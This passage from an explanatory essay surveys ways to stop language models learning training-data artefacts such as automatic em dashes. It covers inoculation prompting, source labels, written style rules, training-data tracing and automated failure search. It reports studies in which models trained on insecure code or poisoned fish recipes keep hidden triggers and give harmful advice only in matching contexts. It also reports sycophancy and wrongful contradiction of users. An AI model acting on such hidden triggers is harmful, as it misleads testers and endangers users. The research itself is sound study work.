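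These models could learn, without being told what the symbol meant, that text with it was worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that domain names would do the same for real pretraining data. But a site can be rich in facts without faithfully recording what people typed, so a model that learned to favour well-edited sites might also pick up their automatic typography.

Training with labels can make a model worse at working out what kind of text it is dealing with when the prompt is short. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found this in tests on artificial languages with known rules. Models trained with labels caught up only when the prompt was longer. Chatbots often get short prompts, so this could matter in practice.

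### Asking for the fault during training

Developers can also give a model another explanation for an artefact during *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In *inoculation prompting*, they add to the training examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction after training.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this on two habits that always occurred together. They rewrote the answers to short English maths questions in Spanish, all in capital letters. After training on these examples, GPT-4.1 showed both habits even in ordinary conversations unrelated to maths.

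Tan and colleagues then trained another copy on the same questions and answers, but put "You always speak in Spanish" before each one. When given new questions without that instruction, this copy answered in English and still often used capitals. When they instead put "You always capitalize your responses" before the examples, the model answered in Spanish without the capitals. The training answers were identical in both cases, so the developer's instruction determined which habit the model kept.

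Their explanation is that the instruction makes the habit less surprising to the model. Suppose GPT-4.1 would normally answer an English question in Spanish 0.1% of the time. The choice of language adds $-\ln 0.001\approx 6.9$ to the training loss, and training has to change the model a good deal to reduce it. If the instruction makes Spanish 99% likely, the choice adds only about 0.01. The model then has little left to learn about Spanish, so training mostly teaches it to write in capitals.

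To check this, they first taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals with the instruction "You are Bob". The instruction worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly. This supports the explanation, because the instruction only implies Spanish to a model that has learned about Bob. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on the capitals, and they don't know why.

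Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), tests something closer to an artefact of data production. They selected restaurant reviews so that those mentioning the ambiance were always positive and the others were not. A model trained to score reviews learned this shortcut and did badly on new reviews where the pattern was reversed. Telling the model during training to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse.

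The developer therefore has to know what the shortcut is and describe it accurately. The wording can also matter. One instruction in a test on flattery began "Behave as if", and changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

To keep a model from learning em dashes as a norm, a developer could fine-tune it on blog posts with the instruction to replace double hyphens with em dashes. None of these experiments tried that, though they did cover capital letters, which are also a matter of typography. The method requires a model that can follow the instruction, and any current chatbot can write an em dash.

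### How the unwanted habit comes back

Inoculation often ties a habit to a context without removing it. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, repeated the Spanish and capitals experiment and found that a fixed instruction suppressed both habits, including the one they wanted to keep. They attribute this to the model's ability to associate everything in the training examples with the fixed instruction at the top. Using thousands of different wordings of the instruction restored the wanted habit but also strengthened the unwanted one. They trained only one model for each result, so the details are uncertain.

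*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained on harmful examples, such as insecure code. Such training can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Inoculation prevented this on the usual tests, but the bad behaviour returned when new instructions resembled the inoculation instruction used in training, sometimes even when they meant the opposite.

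Adding good examples had a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. The 20% that used fish also contained poison. The model gave no bad answers to general questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were bad when the question was about a fishing trip.

Such conditional behaviour matters less for punctuation. A model that writes em dashes only when its instructions resemble a WordPress blog has learned something true about the written record, and arguably behaves as it should. But if a model gives dangerous advice only when someone mentions fish, it is harder to test and may seem safe when it isn't.

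More recent methods repair some of these faults. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, deal with behaviour that an instruction can't produce, such as hate speech from a model trained to refuse it. They train a small add-on that makes the model produce the behaviour, attach it while the model learns the real task, and then remove it. The method worked on three habits that instructions couldn't reliably produce, and its simplest version left fewer hidden triggers. Across the nine tests, though, the differences between methods were too uncertain to say how much better it is.

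Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, added a few clean examples, which show the wanted habit without the unwanted one. These were 5% of the data, but the researchers repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. They paired the clean examples with a variety of ordinary instructions and used inoculation on the rest. In six tests, one of them on French and capitals, this reduced the unwanted habit more than ordinary inoculation did and, on average, kept more of the wanted one.

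The method requires the developer to know which examples are clean. Mistaking bad examples for clean ones brought back much of the unwanted habit, while the opposite mistake did little harm. For dashes, the clean examples could be blog posts whose host still has the text as typed. A small number might be enough, since repetition helped even when clean examples were only 1% of the data.

Suppressing a habit also doesn't teach the model what to do instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim, even though the training was meant to stop them from agreeing with such claims. Similarly, a model that has stopped changing double hyphens to em dashes might start changing them to commas.

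### Writing the rule down

A company can tell the model how to write instead of changing the training data. OpenAI's published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, includes guidance on style. Anthropic publishes the *system prompts* for its Claude apps, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. In 2025 these included an instruction not to use lists in casual conversation. A company can also use such rules in post-training by giving them to the people or models that grade answers.

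A written rule is easy to add, and users can read it and object to it. It works only partly, since GPT-4.1 kept using some em dashes after Freeburg banned them. A rule about the model's own writing also doesn't cover how it treats other people's. A model could obey a ban on em dashes and still tell a blogger that double hyphens are wrong. The rule should therefore cover editing explicitly, for example by requiring the model to leave an author's dashes alone unless the author asks for a house style.

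Someone can write a rule against a specific artefact only after noticing it. OpenAI told its programming tool not to mention goblins after employees had counted the mentions, and nobody would have thought of that instruction beforehand. A more general rule, such as "follow the conventions of careful human writers", doesn't solve the problem, because the model has to work out what careful writers do from training data in which em dashes have replaced hyphens. It could follow the rule and still reproduce every artefact it had mistaken for careful writing.

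Rules can also conflict with what a model has learned elsewhere. In the trading-ship experiment, a few contrary examples changed what the model did, though it still endorsed its charter in conversation. A company should therefore check the model's edits as well as ask whether it agrees with the rule.

### Looking for artefacts nobody has noticed

One way to find an artefact's source is to search the training text for the model's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for models whose training text is public. It looks for the longest passages in an answer that also occur word for word in the training data, then ranks the documents that contain them. It can search trillions of tokens because its index lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of what follows. Finding a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary, and takes about 40 comparisons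 for a trillion positions.

Exact matching should work well for a phrase like "vegetative electron microscopy", which is rare and which models reproduce exactly. It works less well once the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on pieces of 7 tokens, but much worse on pieces longer than 15, because each changed name broke the match. Exact matching is useless for an em dash, since the search would return a vast number of pages.

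*Influence functions* don't need exact matches. They estimate how a model's loss on an answer would change if one training page counted slightly more:

$$-\nabla L(\text{answer})^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(\text{page}).$$

Here $\nabla L$ describes how the loss on a piece of text changes with each of the model's parameters, and $H$ corrects for the way the parameters interact. The calculation takes a lot of computation for a large model, so researchers approximate it. This method could help identify which kinds of page led a chatbot to use dashes. But the score depends only on the training text, so a page where the writer typed an em dash would get exactly the same score as an identical page where WordPress inserted it.

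Both methods start from an answer that already looks odd. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, search for odd answers automatically. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to "Is 5+8=13?" by saying that this is incorrect and that the correct answer is 13. They attribute such replies to accidental patterns in post-training data, where a certain way of asking happens to go with a certain kind of answer.

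Their program, SURF, starts from a description of a type of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. It randomly combines features of questions, such as "is in Russian" or "asks for a yes or no", and has a language model write questions with those features. Another model scores the answers from 0 to 100 for how badly they fail. Features from the worst cases get more weight in the next round, and the search usually converges after 5 to 15 rounds. In the search for wrongful contradictions, 52% of the final cases from Haiku 4.5 and 9% of those from Claude Opus 4.5 were real failures. These figures describe the worst questions SURF could find, so ordinary users would see far fewer failures.

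A companion program, TURF, searches the post-training data for the cause. Murray and colleagues used it on Tülu 3, whose post-training data is public, and often found a simple explanation, such as a narrow set of examples used to represent a broad idea. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial chatbots because the companies keep the data private.

SURF still needs a person to describe the type of failure and a language model to recognise it. If that model learned from the same converted pages, it might classify correcting a double hyphen as good proofreading and give it a score of zero.

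Comparing two copies of the same text avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of good writing. Czuma's audit compared copies of journal abstracts, using a list of characters he had chosen beforehand. A program could instead list every difference between a blog's stored posts and its published pages, and count how often each one occurs. Curly quotation marks, dashes and backwards apostrophes would all appear near the top, even if nobody had suspected them.

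Deduplication already finds many such copies, and recording how they differ before deleting the extras would take little extra work. A person would still have to work out which copy came first, and comparing copies can't help anyone find what selection removed from the collection altogether. Once somebody knows about a conversion, the developer can normalise it, label it or write a rule about it.

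| Remedy | What somebody must know | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalising | Which characters stand for the same mark | Reasoning, no direct test | Erases deliberate choices |
| Crop labels | How the program cut each picture | Sample pictures from Podell and colleagues | Needs a record of every crop |
| Source labels | Where each text came from, and which label to use later | Better test scores for Gao and colleagues, nothing on punctuation | Changes the style and subject too |
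| Inoculation | What the unwanted habit is | Several fine-tuning experiments | Can weaken good habits and leave hidden triggers |
| Written rules | The artefact and the preferred behaviour | Models obey in part | Misses whatever nobody has noticed |
| Tracing | The full training text | Works for exact phrases | Can't separate typed from converted dashes |
| Automated search | The type of failure | Odd answers from every model that Murray and colleagues tested | The judge may share the artefact |
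| Comparing copies | Which copy is the original | Czuma's audit of abstracts | Few texts survive in both forms |
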